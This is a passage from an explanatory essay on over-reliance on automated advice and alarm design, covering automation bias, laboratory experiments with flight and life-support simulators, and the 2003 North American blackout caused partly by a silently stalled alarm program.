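# Over-reliance on AI recommendations, and alarms for when the assistant has no advice

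## How people come to depend on automated advice, and what an alarm is for

Over-reliance on automated advice means following or depending on an automated adviser when it would have been better to check the advice or decide alone. Researchers have studied the problem for more than forty years, first in process plants and aircraft cockpits, and later in hospitals, cars and software. The European Union's AI Act names this tendency and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of it (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). A closely related problem is what an adviser should do when it has no advice to give, because people who depend on it may not notice that advice is missing.

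For example, a program in a power-grid control room might monitor the load on the lines and recommend a switching action when one of them nears its limit. Its recommendations have been right for eight months. Then, during a night shift, the flow on one line begins to climb and the recommendation panel is blank. The operators can't tell why from the screen, and the right response depends on the reason. The program may have checked the grid and found that no action is needed, in which case they could carry on. It may have found a problem but no solution, and they would have to work one out by hand. Or it may have crashed or stopped receiving new measurements, and they would need to call the software engineers and watch every line themselves.

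The operator is whoever decides or acts with a system's help and is responsible for the result, such as a grid controller, pilot, radiologist or programmer. The assistant is any automated system that gives the operator advice, whether or not it uses machine learning. An abstention is a decision by the assistant to give no recommendation on a case, and a no-recommendation signal is an explicit message that it has no reliable advice. A silent failure is a loss of function that the system does not report. A blank panel could mean an unannounced abstention, a silent failure, or that nothing needs the operator's attention.

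### Two errors and two habits

An operator who acts on wrong advice makes a commission error. In the 2003 Iraq War, US Army crews followed the Patriot missile system's threat classification and fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The crews had already seen that some of the displays were wrong, according to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). Whole organisations can make the same error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the UK Post Office, where 736 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted because managers found mass embezzlement easier to believe than a fault in the accounting software.

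An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the assistant did not point it out. For example, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the crew did not step in before the ship ran aground.

Two habits that overlap a good deal lie behind these errors. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants, and automation bias is giving automated advice more weight than the evidence supports. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on both in 2010 and traced them to excessive trust. They also found that automation bias tends to be stronger when an assistant recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis, and when it doesn't show users how confident it is in each case.

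### How trust outgrows the evidence

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This attitude is distinct from the behaviour of depending on an assistant, and either can occur without the other. For example, an operator may trust an assistant but be too busy to switch it on. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and overtrust is trust that exceeds this.

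Operators come to trust an assistant as they check its advice and keep finding it right. After some weeks they check less, so they find fewer of its errors. They take the clean record as a sign of quality and check even less. Lee and See call this a closed loop, in which people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Laboratory experiments have since measured the decline in checking.

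Suppose the advice is wrong in 1% of cases and a check always reveals the error. An operator who checks all of 1,000 cases finds about 10 errors. One who checks only 200 finds about 2, and if that operator counts the 800 unchecked cases as correct, the error rate appears to be 0.2%. Dividing the 2 errors by the 200 checks gives the correct rate of 1%, but this estimate becomes less reliable as the operator checks fewer cases. With only 50 checks, the operator has about a 60% chance of finding no errors, and then cannot easily tell a 1% error rate from a rate of zero.

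The loop should be weaker where errors come to light without a check, as when a navigation system sends a driver into a dead end. It should be strongest where the advice is "no action needed" and nothing would usually have gone wrong anyway. Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the Autopilot driving system in the weeks before its first fatal US accident in 2016. In an email that Kahn and colleagues quote, he praised its performance and admitted to driving past exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

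Distrust can reinforce itself in the same way. An operator who does not use the assistant gets little chance to see it work, especially if it controls equipment directly and its behaviour is visible only when it is switched on. Lee and See suggest that a small difference in initial trust can therefore leave one person fully dependent on a system and another doing everything by hand. They also caution against treating complacency as a simple character flaw. In one experiment they review, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

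### When checking less is sensible

Checking takes time, and the operator has other work. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that the check catches the error, L the loss from acting on wrong advice and c the cost of the check. Say that wrong advice costs ten hours of repair work, and that a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors. If the assistant errs once in 1,000 cases, each check saves about half a minute on average (0.001 × 0.8 × 600 minutes) and costs two. The operator is right to skip it, and remains right even on the one occasion when the advice turns out wrong. During an ice storm the same assistant might err once in 50 cases. Now the check saves almost ten minutes, and skipping it is over-reliance.

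So less checking becomes over-reliance when the operator's estimate of p is below the true value, which is what the loop produces, or when the operator applies an accurate average to a case that is not average. Lee and See use the term specificity for trust that changes with the system's capability, from one function to another and from one moment to the next. An operator who knows how well the assistant performs over a year may still misjudge how well it is performing tonight.

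Evidence from newer systems fits this account quite well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did annotation work with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Effort raises c, and a favourable attitude plausibly lowers the user's estimate of p. The size and persistence of the bias vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so no single figure applies to every workplace. Proposed remedies include giving users accurate expectations of the system and running "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests its staff for over-reliance. The report stresses that the usefulness of these remedies depends heavily on the setting.

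The value of d can also fall. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. A checker who is out of practice gets less from each check, so the case for checking weakens even if the assistant's quality stays the same.

Jovchevski and colleagues keep the term automation bias but limit it to cases where the operator had access to contrary evidence, meaning evidence that someone with the right expertise could recognise with suitable effort. They exclude errors that an unreasonable workload forces on the operator, and they accept that following a system may be rational when it clearly outperforms people on a task they cannot verify. They also distinguish weak bias, where the operator never consults the contrary evidence, from strong bias, where the operator has attended to it and follows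 the assistant anyway. They compare weak bias to negligence and treat strong bias as a surrender of judgement.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is miscalibrated when it exceeds what the system can do, regardless of how confident the user feels. This is their reply to the objection that people who abandon their own view may simply lack confidence in it, and may be right to. They draw on an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates of tumour-cell percentages with AI help. In 67 cases, the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's. The change improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as bias.

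The losses in that count prove little on their own, because even a sensible policy of deferring will lose some cases, and chance could easily produce a split of 38 to 29. A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues is better evidence. Among players who had judged their partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when given advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as an expert's made no significant difference.

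### What an alarm is for

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to take over the watching. Its purpose is to direct the operator's attention, so that they can look elsewhere until the display needs checking.

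Bainbridge then asked who notices when the alarm system itself is not working. Operators will not watch automatics that have run acceptably for a long time, and making them keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The job is also close to contradictory, since the operator must judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than the operator. Where someone must notice a rare event quickly, Bainbridge recommended artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", but warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights confuses people. *Ironies of Automation* also argues that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide the trend until it is beyond control.

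An alarm informs the operator both when it sounds and when it is quiet. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished how operators respond in each case. Compliance is the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, and reliance, in this narrow sense, is the tendency to hold off while it is quiet. Too much compliance produces commission errors and too much reliance produces omission errors, so over-reliance in the broad sense covers both.

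In principle, each kind of alarm error should damage only one response. False alarms lower compliance because they give the operator a reason to doubt the alarm when it sounds, while misses lower reliance because they give a reason to doubt its silence. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, tests how independent the two responses are. Other experiments have found that one kind of error can affect both. Dixon and Wickens reported in 2006 that false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. One plausible reason is that the operator hears every false alarm but learns of only some misses.

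Designers cannot eliminate both missed dangers and false alarms just by adjusting a given detector's sensitivity. A more sensitive setting catches more dangers but also gives more false alarms. In most safety-critical work, designers reasonably choose the sensitive setting because a missed danger is worse than an unnecessary check.

### One true alarm in 54

How much the sensitive setting costs depends on how rare the danger is. The positive predictive value of an alarm is the share of alarms that are true:

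PPV = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose danger occurs in 1 of every 1,000 time intervals (b = 0.001), and the alarm detects 95% of dangers (s = 0.95) but also sounds in 5% of safe intervals (f = 0.05). In 100,000 intervals there are 100 dangers, and the alarm detects 95 of them. It also sounds in 4,995 of the 99,900 safe intervals. Of the 5,090 alarms, 95 are true, which is 1.9%, or about 1 in 54.

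Better detection would hardly help. An alarm that caught all 100 dangers would still be right only once in 51 times. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would make about 1 alarm in 6 true, and the rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of them to be true. The original alarm is still useful, because danger is about 19 times as likely when it sounds (1.9% instead of 0.1%), and that may well justify a quick look. But an operator who ignores it will be right 53 times in 54, and will learn from experience that ignoring it works.

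The alarm stays quiet in 94,910 intervals and misses a danger in 5 of them, or about 1 in 19,000. Relying on that silence is reasonable as long as the alarm is running. If it has stopped, the panel looks the same, but a quiet interval carries the ordinary risk of 1 in 1,000, which is nineteen times as high.

### Floods, fatigue and the price of a signal

Alarm floods and alarm fatigue both involve too many alarms, but they are different problems. An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. It may last only minutes, and every alarm in it may be true, since one broken component can push dozens of measurements out of range. Alarm fatigue is a weaker response to alarms after long exposure to many false or unimportant ones. It builds up over weeks or months and can slow the response to an alarm even when no others are sounding. Reducing false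 alarms would ease fatigue but do little for a flood of true ones. Managing a flood requires grouping, ranking or holding back alarms while the operator deals with the most urgent.

A no-recommendation signal can cause both problems. Suppose the grid program reassesses the network every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If it signals only when it has looked for a solution and found none, that might happen in 2% of assessments, or about 6 times a day. If it signals whenever its advice is somewhat uncertain, the share might be 20%, or about 58 signals a day. Many of those will concern situations that would have resolved themselves, so the operator will learn to dismiss the signals, much as with the alarm that is right once in 54 times. But if the program signals only when it finds no solution, then on some nights its advice will be uncertain, the panel will stay blank, and the operator will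 assume that all is well.

Another option is to reverse the signal. Lee and See describe automation that indicates normal operation, so that the loss of the indication is the cue to act. A steady "running, no action needed" light would distinguish a quiet night from a crash without interrupting anyone, but only if the light depends on the program running and somebody notices when it goes out. Bainbridge's observation about long-reliable automatics gives reason to doubt that anybody would notice.

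When an assistant signals more often that it has no recommendation, fewer gaps in its advice go unnoticed, but its users are interrupted more often. Designers have to balance the two. Industry approached this by limiting alarm rates, and such limits came up in the aftermath of the 1994 Milford Haven refinery explosion. A 2021 power-grid competition made the limit part of the assistant's task by giving it an attention budget, which capped how many alarms it could send in a period.

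## Laboratory experiments on checking an automated adviser

In an experiment, researchers can give identical problems to people with and without an automated aid, and decide in advance when the aid will fail. They can then compare how often each group goes wrong. An accident report can show that a crew followed bad advice, but not how often the same crew would have gone wrong without the assistant. In some experiments, researchers can also record what each person looked at before acting.

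### A flight task with and without an aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), no earlier study had made this comparison directly for cockpit tasks.

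Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed each waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. There were 100 events over about an hour, and the aid handled 88 correctly. It stayed silent on six, which gave students a chance to make an omission error, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always right. Everything was on one screen, so students could check the aid with little more than a glance.

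Students without the aid missed 3% of the six events on which it was silent, while students with the aid missed 41%. They also followed 65% of its wrong directives. Skitka, in *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA, gives the counts behind these rates: an average of 0.18 missed events out of six without the aid and 2.44 with it, and 3.92 wrong directives followed out of six. Only one student followed none of the wrong directives, and 23% followed all of them. (A sentence in the NASA report puts the aided group's accuracy on the silent events at 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six make it 59%.)

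The unaided students did better on the 12 events that the aid got wrong, but the aided group gave more correct responses over all 100 events (88.67 against 83.68). It gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 routine events and lost about 6 on the other 12. On these numbers, the aid is worth having unless an error on one of those 12 events does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on a routine event, which it easily could in a cockpit.

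The aid made the difference, since the unaided students had just as little at stake and caught 97% of the same events. But a working pilot's miss rate might be well below 41%. The students were earning course credit and lost nothing by making a mistake, so L, in the earlier discussion of when a check is worthwhile, was close to zero, and perhaps they were right not to check.

Overestimating the aid's reliability also seems unlikely to explain the errors. The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct directives, but afterwards the students estimated both figures at about 81 or 82% on average. Errors were more closely associated with feeling that the aid had taken over part of the job. Students who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more events (0.44). They answered after the session, so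 some may have been trying to explain their own behaviour.

Skitka's team then tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no measurable difference, although the "co-pilots" also had multiplication problems to do. Neither displaying the word "Verify" with every directive nor telling students that they must verify helped. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them did better, following an average of 2.59 wrong directives out of six, compared with 3.84 after the normal training.

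The explanation had no effect on omission errors. This may be because a forewarned person can be suspicious of a wrong directive, but when the adviser is silent, they have no such cue and can only catch the problem by continuing to watch the gauges.

### A simulated life-support plant

The flight task recorded whether a student responded, but not what the student had looked at. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology addressed this with AutoCAMS, a simulation of the life-support system in a space capsule. It hides most readings until the operator clicks on them, so the computer can log every check. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two experiments with it.

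Most of the time the plant runs automatically, keeping oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. When a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor fails, a red master alarm comes on and a clock starts. The operator must work out the cause, choose the matching repair order from a menu, and control the affected subsystem by hand during the 60-second repair. If the order is wrong, the alarm stays red. The operator must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a communication icon that appears about twice a minute, so checking takes time away from other work.

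The assistant, AFIRA, offers a diagnosis as soon as the alarm comes on. The simplest version gives only the diagnosis, another adds a list of recommended actions, and the most automated one carries out the whole repair once the operator confirms the diagnosis.

To check a diagnosis, the operator clicks on a tank, flow meter or history graph to see its reading for ten seconds. The researchers worked out in advance which checks were needed to verify the diagnosis of each fault. The simplest faults needed two readings, moderately difficult ones three or four, and the hardest two readings plus two test interventions in the plant. To measure complacency, the researchers calculate the share of these checks that the operator makes between the alarm and the first repair order.

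In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for a day, passed a test on the faults and were explicitly warned to check AFIRA's diagnoses. Fourteen worked without the aid and 42 used one of its three versions. As long as AFIRA was right, the students who used it diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% in the manual group, and worked faster. They made 93.5% of the necessary checks, but were less thorough with the hardest faults, especially when using the version that did the repairs itself.

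After 18 correct diagnoses, AFIRA gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students using it accepted it. In the manual group, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly. Acceptance did not differ significantly between versions of the aid, ranging from 36% for the most automated version to 50% for the one that added a list of actions.

### Checks without attention

Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted AFIRA. The click log showed that students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while students who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the readings without taking them in.

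In the second experiment, the researchers tested this by stopping the simulation just after the student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asking what the student had seen. All 88 students used the most automated version. Eleven accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had skipped necessary checks, and the other five had made them all. Of those five, four could not correctly report what had been on the screen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted AFIRA's diagnosis, when the flow had been much lower. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and that student could not say clearly why. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

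Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. In *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey say they admitted only people who had passed a 45-minute test of finding and managing faults by hand.

These results only partly fit Jovchevski and colleagues' division between weak and strong bias. The six students who skipped checks look like weak bias and the one who knew better looks like strong bias, but the other four consulted the evidence without taking it in. A workplace rule that operators must open certain screens before accepting advice would not prevent such cases, and a log of their clicks would show that they had opened every required screen. Bainbridge had made a similar point about requiring operators to keep written logs. Consulting evidence without taking it in lowers d, the chance that a check catches the error, in the inequality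 for when a check is worthwhile, and the operator cannot easily notice the drop.

### What one failure teaches

Half of the 88 students in the second experiment saw AFIRA give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When AFIRA was wrong at the end, 2 of these 44 students accepted its diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The difference is statistically significant, but only 11 students in total accepted the wrong diagnosis.

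The researchers also asked the students to rate their trust in AFIRA on a ten-point scale, hiding the question among 17 others to disguise its purpose. Among students in the longer sessions who had not seen an early failure, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, then fell to slightly below its starting level after a single wrong diagnosis. Among those who had seen the early failure, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline during that time, and they made 97.4% of the necessary checks across the session, against 92.0% in the other group. People can therefore report trusting an aid again and still keep checking it, which supports Lee and See's insistence on distinguishing the attitude from the behaviour.

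Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had already tried this as a training method. They exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses during training and only told the others that the aid, AFIRA, could fail. Participants who had seen the failures checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but an exploratory analysis found that they did not look at the plant any more often while AFIRA was giving no diagnosis.

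In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then reversed the test. During training, AFIRA announced all ten faults for one group but failed to announce two of them for the other. Both groups had heard the same warning that it might fail. In the main session, AFIRA missed two more faults, and at the end it announced one but misdiagnosed it. The results cover 23 engineering students.

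At the first unannounced fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such misses in training. The trained students had also checked more readings between faults, about 19 a minute compared with 14 for the warning-only group. At the second unannounced fault, the failure rates were similar, at 22% for the warning-only group and 18% for the trained group. Apparently, experiencing one real miss had taught the warning-only group what the others had learnt in training.

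None of this carried over to the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students accepted it, with hardly any difference between the groups, even though all of them had already worked through at least two faults that AFIRA missed. Students who accepted it had made about half of the relevant checks on earlier faults, while those who caught it had made 89%. Bahner and colleagues conclude that omission and commission errors are independent. With 23 people they could easily have missed a moderate link, but the training effect was specific in both experiments. One would expect something like this from Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, since an operator can doubt an alarm's silence without doubting its message.

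A reliance drill that plants only wrong recommendations will probably leave people unprepared for missing ones, and vice versa. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover each function of the aid and the ways it can fail. The looking-without-seeing results suggest that a drill should also ask people what they saw, since a list of the screens they opened may be misleading. The case for drills is strongest where the real failure is rare and serious. Untrained students became vigilant only after one missed fault, and a drill lets operators experience that first miss when it can do no harm. These experiments followed the effect of a drill for a couple of hours at most, so how often it needs repeating is unknown from them.

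### How much the experiments show about growing trust

Results from AutoCAMS only partly support the idea of a loop in which a clean record builds trust. Trust ratings rose while the aid was right, but the checking needed to confirm a diagnosis held steady from block to block in both of the 2012 experiments. The checks that students dropped over time were useful but not necessary, and Manzey and colleagues regard dropping them as a sensible way to save effort. A longer run of good advice also did not make people more likely to accept bad advice. Among students who had never seen a failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and 3 of 22 after twenty. These numbers are too small to show that experience made anyone more careful, but if the loop held, more students should have accepted the wrong diagnosis after the longer run.

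Steady checking over one afternoon is weak evidence against the loop. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory experiment has only a few hours to capture effects that usually develop over months or years. The students had learnt to run the plant by hand within the last few days and had just been warned to check. AFIRA also failed far more often than a good industrial assistant would. A control-room operator whose assistant has been right for months is in a different position. Only repeated measurements of the same people over weeks would settle the matter. The clinical study mentioned earlier lasted three months, but it measured doctors' unaided skill, not how much they checked. Logs from coding agents come closer to the measurements needed.

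There was weak evidence that manual skill can decline even within a day. After two hours with the version of AFIRA that carried out repairs, students were slightly worse at controlling the oxygen level by hand than at the start, whereas students who kept doing repairs themselves improved. Fault diagnosis did not get worse. Manzey and colleagues think such losses may be larger in real work than in their experiment.

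Using students as participants is a separate limitation that could bias the results in either direction. Students in the AutoCAMS experiments may have been careless because they got a fixed fee and weren't running a real plant, or unusually diligent because they were fresh and knew they were in a study. Professionals can also rely too much on automated advice. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

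The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The share of people who accepted a first wrong diagnosis ranged from about 20% to about 75% across the AutoCAMS experiments, even though the participants were similar and the plant was nearly the same. Anyone who wants a figure for a particular control room would have to measure it there.

### AI support in a simulated control room

Newer experiments use more realistic plants. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) put 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. They split the participants into four groups of 23, each with one more kind of support than the last. The first group had a basic alarm system, the second had one that filtered out non-critical alarms, the third also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth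 also had an AI system that recommended actions. Comparing the last two groups therefore isolates the effect of the AI recommender, and comparing the first three shows what better alarms and procedures can do without it.

Each participant faced three plant faults. In the hardest, cooling fails in the heat-recovery section, setting off a flood of alarms. The operator cannot repair the cooling from the control room, and for 18 minutes has to keep the reactor from overheating until a colleague in the field can fix it.

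In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared people with and without an AI recommender in a simulated formaldehyde plant, with 47 participants. The recommender selects the relevant procedure and suggests specific settings as conditions change. They report that it improved performance and lowered workload. They are less consistent about situational awareness, which is how well the operator understands what the plant is doing and where it is heading. They report an increase in the abstract, but in the introduction they warn of a potential decrease and of over-reliance. They recommend the system particularly for moments of information overload and for junior operators, although those are also the conditions in which a person is probably least able to check it.

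In Amazu and colleagues' three scenarios, all the faults are in the plant. Such scenarios can show how much sound advice helps during an alarm flood. AutoCAMS cannot show this because it presents only one fault at a time. To measure over-reliance, the scenarios would also need cases where the recommender gives wrong advice or none.

Both teams also try to predict from plant records whether an operator is about to fail. Amazu and colleagues use data such as reaction times, the number of process displays an operator opens, and which alarms the operator silences or acknowledges. A real control room could collect these data without eye-tracking glasses. Abbas and colleagues report 95.8% accuracy using records of this kind. Warning a struggling operator could be valuable, but a count of opened displays would not identify the AutoCAMS students who opened every reading and absorbed none of them.

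### An alert without advice

An assistant that cannot recommend an action may still be able to alert the operator that something needs attention. Whether an alert without a recommendation is useful depends on how people respond to it.

Some older evidence favours withholding the recommendation. Manzey and colleagues review an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail in flight. One aid showed where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid had recommended actions. The first AutoCAMS experiment found no such difference in accepted errors, but even its simplest aid named a specific fault, so it was not really neutral.

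Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied the question with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. Chess suits this kind of experiment because programs play far better than people and can grade every move. The participants played full games. In some, an action signal showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, an attention signal marked the same moments as important but didn't show a move. In the rest, they had no help.

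Action signals improved the immediate move more than attention signals did, but on the following moves players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect, in which a player who follows a strong move without working out the reasons for it lands in a position they did not plan. Attention signals improved the later moves as well as the immediate one. Overall, players did better with either kind of signal than with none. Attention signals gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of action signals, but helped weaker players less.

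An alert without advice can therefore be useful if the person who receives it can find the answer. But if operators' skills have slipped because the assistant usually supplies the action, such an alert will help them less when the assistant abstains. Time also matters, and Poulidis and colleagues recommend action signals where people must respond at once, such as when pilots are warned of a mid-air collision.

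The chess signals were also better than most workplaces can expect. The program correctly identified critical moments, so players didn't face a stream of false alerts that they might learn to ignore. It also had the best move each time but withheld it. A grid assistant that reports having no recommendation may be in a situation it can't solve, and it could be misjudging which moments are critical for the same reason.

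## The 2003 North American blackout and the alarm system that stopped without notice

An alarm can only help an operator if the alarm system is running. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm program at the electricity company FirstEnergy stalled, and the operators in its Ohio control room worked for almost an hour and a half without realising it. Soon after four o'clock, a blackout spread from Ohio across an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. The two governments set up the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force to investigate, and its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from phone transcripts, computer records and interviews.

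### How the alarm program stalled

FirstEnergy ran its grid with an energy management system, a set of programs that collected measurements from power plants and substations and displayed them to the operators. The alarm program checked this data and raised a status alarm when a switch or breaker had changed position or was in the wrong one, and a limit alarm when a measurement, such as the voltage on a line, had passed a preset limit. It alerted operators with a sound, a change on the screen and an entry in a log.

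The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. Shortly afterwards the program got stuck processing one event, and new data piled up until the buffers overflowed. A FirstEnergy spokesman blamed a bug set off by a unique combination of events and alarm conditions, according to Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout*.

Nothing alerted the control room when the alarm program stalled. FirstEnergy could have set up the system to raise an alarm for such a failure, but had not. The only change was that no more alarms arrived, which would also be normal on an uneventful afternoon.

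At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed and a backup took over automatically. The program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed at 14:54. Both failures automatically paged the IT staff, who did not tell the operators. By 15:08 the IT staff had restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed all the expected processes running. The alarm program was still frozen, but the IT staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through again.

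There were other signs of trouble while both servers were down. Screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds could take as long as 59 seconds, and the pens on several paper charts drew flat lines because they kept repeating the last measurement. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported the flat lines.

The Register (2004) reported that the operators were unknowingly relying on outdated information. Most of the energy management system, however, was still collecting accurate data and passing it on to neighbouring companies. The operators could have found the lost lines by continually scanning many screens by hand, but they did not know they needed to.

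### The calls that contradicted the screens

A power line trips when protective equipment disconnects it automatically. Three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines tripped and stayed out of service that afternoon before the operators understood what was happening.

| Time | On the grid or in the computers | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm; the alarm program stalls soon after | Work continues as normal |
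| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | No alarm |
| 14:32 | | American Electric Power (AEP), which owns part of that line, phones about the trip; the operators have seen nothing |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line trips | No alarm |
| 15:19 | | AEP phones again to confirm the 14:27 trip; an operator replies that there have been no alarms and sees no problem |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line trips | No alarm |
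| 15:35–15:36 | | Power plants, another FirstEnergy control centre and the regional coordinator phone about disturbances or overloads |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips for the last time | No alarm |
| 15:42 | | An operator tells the IT staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 15:45 | | The shift supervisor tells a manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:06 | Sammis–Star line trips and the blackout begins to spread | |

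At 14:51 the operators discussed AEP's first call among themselves and were concerned that they had seen no sign of the trip, but they did not pursue it. When the calls increased after 15:32, one operator guessed that the trouble was in the local distribution network or was "somebody else's problem". At 15:56, when PJM, the coordinator of a neighbouring region, phoned to report that Sammis–Star was overloaded, FirstEnergy's operators still thought AEP must have lost something major.

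The operators might have realized sooner that the alarms had failed if they had shared what they knew. One sat across the hall from the others, they kept separate handwritten logs, and they rarely passed on what callers had told them. A log entry timed at 14:14 mentions the loss of alarms, but the operator may have written it later, and the Task Force found no sign that this operator told anyone at the time. The Task Force gives two slightly different accounts of what happened at 15:42, which was 88 minutes after the last alarm. In one, an operator alerts the IT staff to the alarm failure, and in the other, calls from the IT staff help convince the operators of it.

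### Reading silence as safety

At 15:19 the operator cited the lack of alarms as a reason for seeing no problem. This is reliance in Meyer's narrow sense, and it led to omission errors as one line after another tripped.

On most days, the operators would have been right to infer from a lack of alarms that the lines were working, and this day seemed ordinary. Demand was high but below the record, and they had handled higher demand earlier that summer. The Harding–Chamberlin and Star–South Canton lines had not had a sustained outage in the previous two and a half years, so no one would have expected alarms from them.

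But the operators had some reason to doubt that the alarm program was running. Staff told the investigators that alarms had failed before, and one said this failure did not surprise him. The earlier failures evidently did not leave the operators as watchful as the AutoCAMS students were after one missed fault, perhaps because those failures had done no harm.

A long silence can suggest that an alarm system has failed. Suppose a control room normally gets six routine alarms an hour at random times, and the initial chance that the alarm program has failed is 1 in 1,000. A working program would be silent for an hour only about 1 time in 400 (e⁻⁶), while a failed one would always be silent. An hour of silence therefore raises the chance of failure to about 29%. If the room normally gets only one alarm an hour, silent hours are common, so an hour of silence raises the chance only to about 0.3%.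 Cutting unnecessary alarms protects operators from fatigue but also makes a failed alarm system harder to notice.

The phone calls were stronger evidence. AEP had confirmed the 14:27 trip from equipment at its own substation, so either AEP was mistaken or FirstEnergy's system had missed the event. An operator could have looked up the breakers on that line. According to the Task Force, FirstEnergy's operators made this check only after AEP told them that the line had tripped and stayed out, at about 15:45. The check took little effort and a lost line could do serious harm, so by the inequality for when a check is worthwhile, they should have made it after the first call.

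### The regional coordinator's missing analysis

FirstEnergy should also have received warnings from its regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO). MISO used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the network to calculate the voltages and flows across it. A contingency analysis program then works out which lines would overload if another line or power plant failed.

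At about 12:15 the state estimator produced a result with too much error, because its model included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the automatic runs, which normally ran every five minutes, and corrected the model. By 13:07 both programs had given good results. The analyst then went to lunch without switching the automatic runs back on, and nobody noticed until about 14:40.

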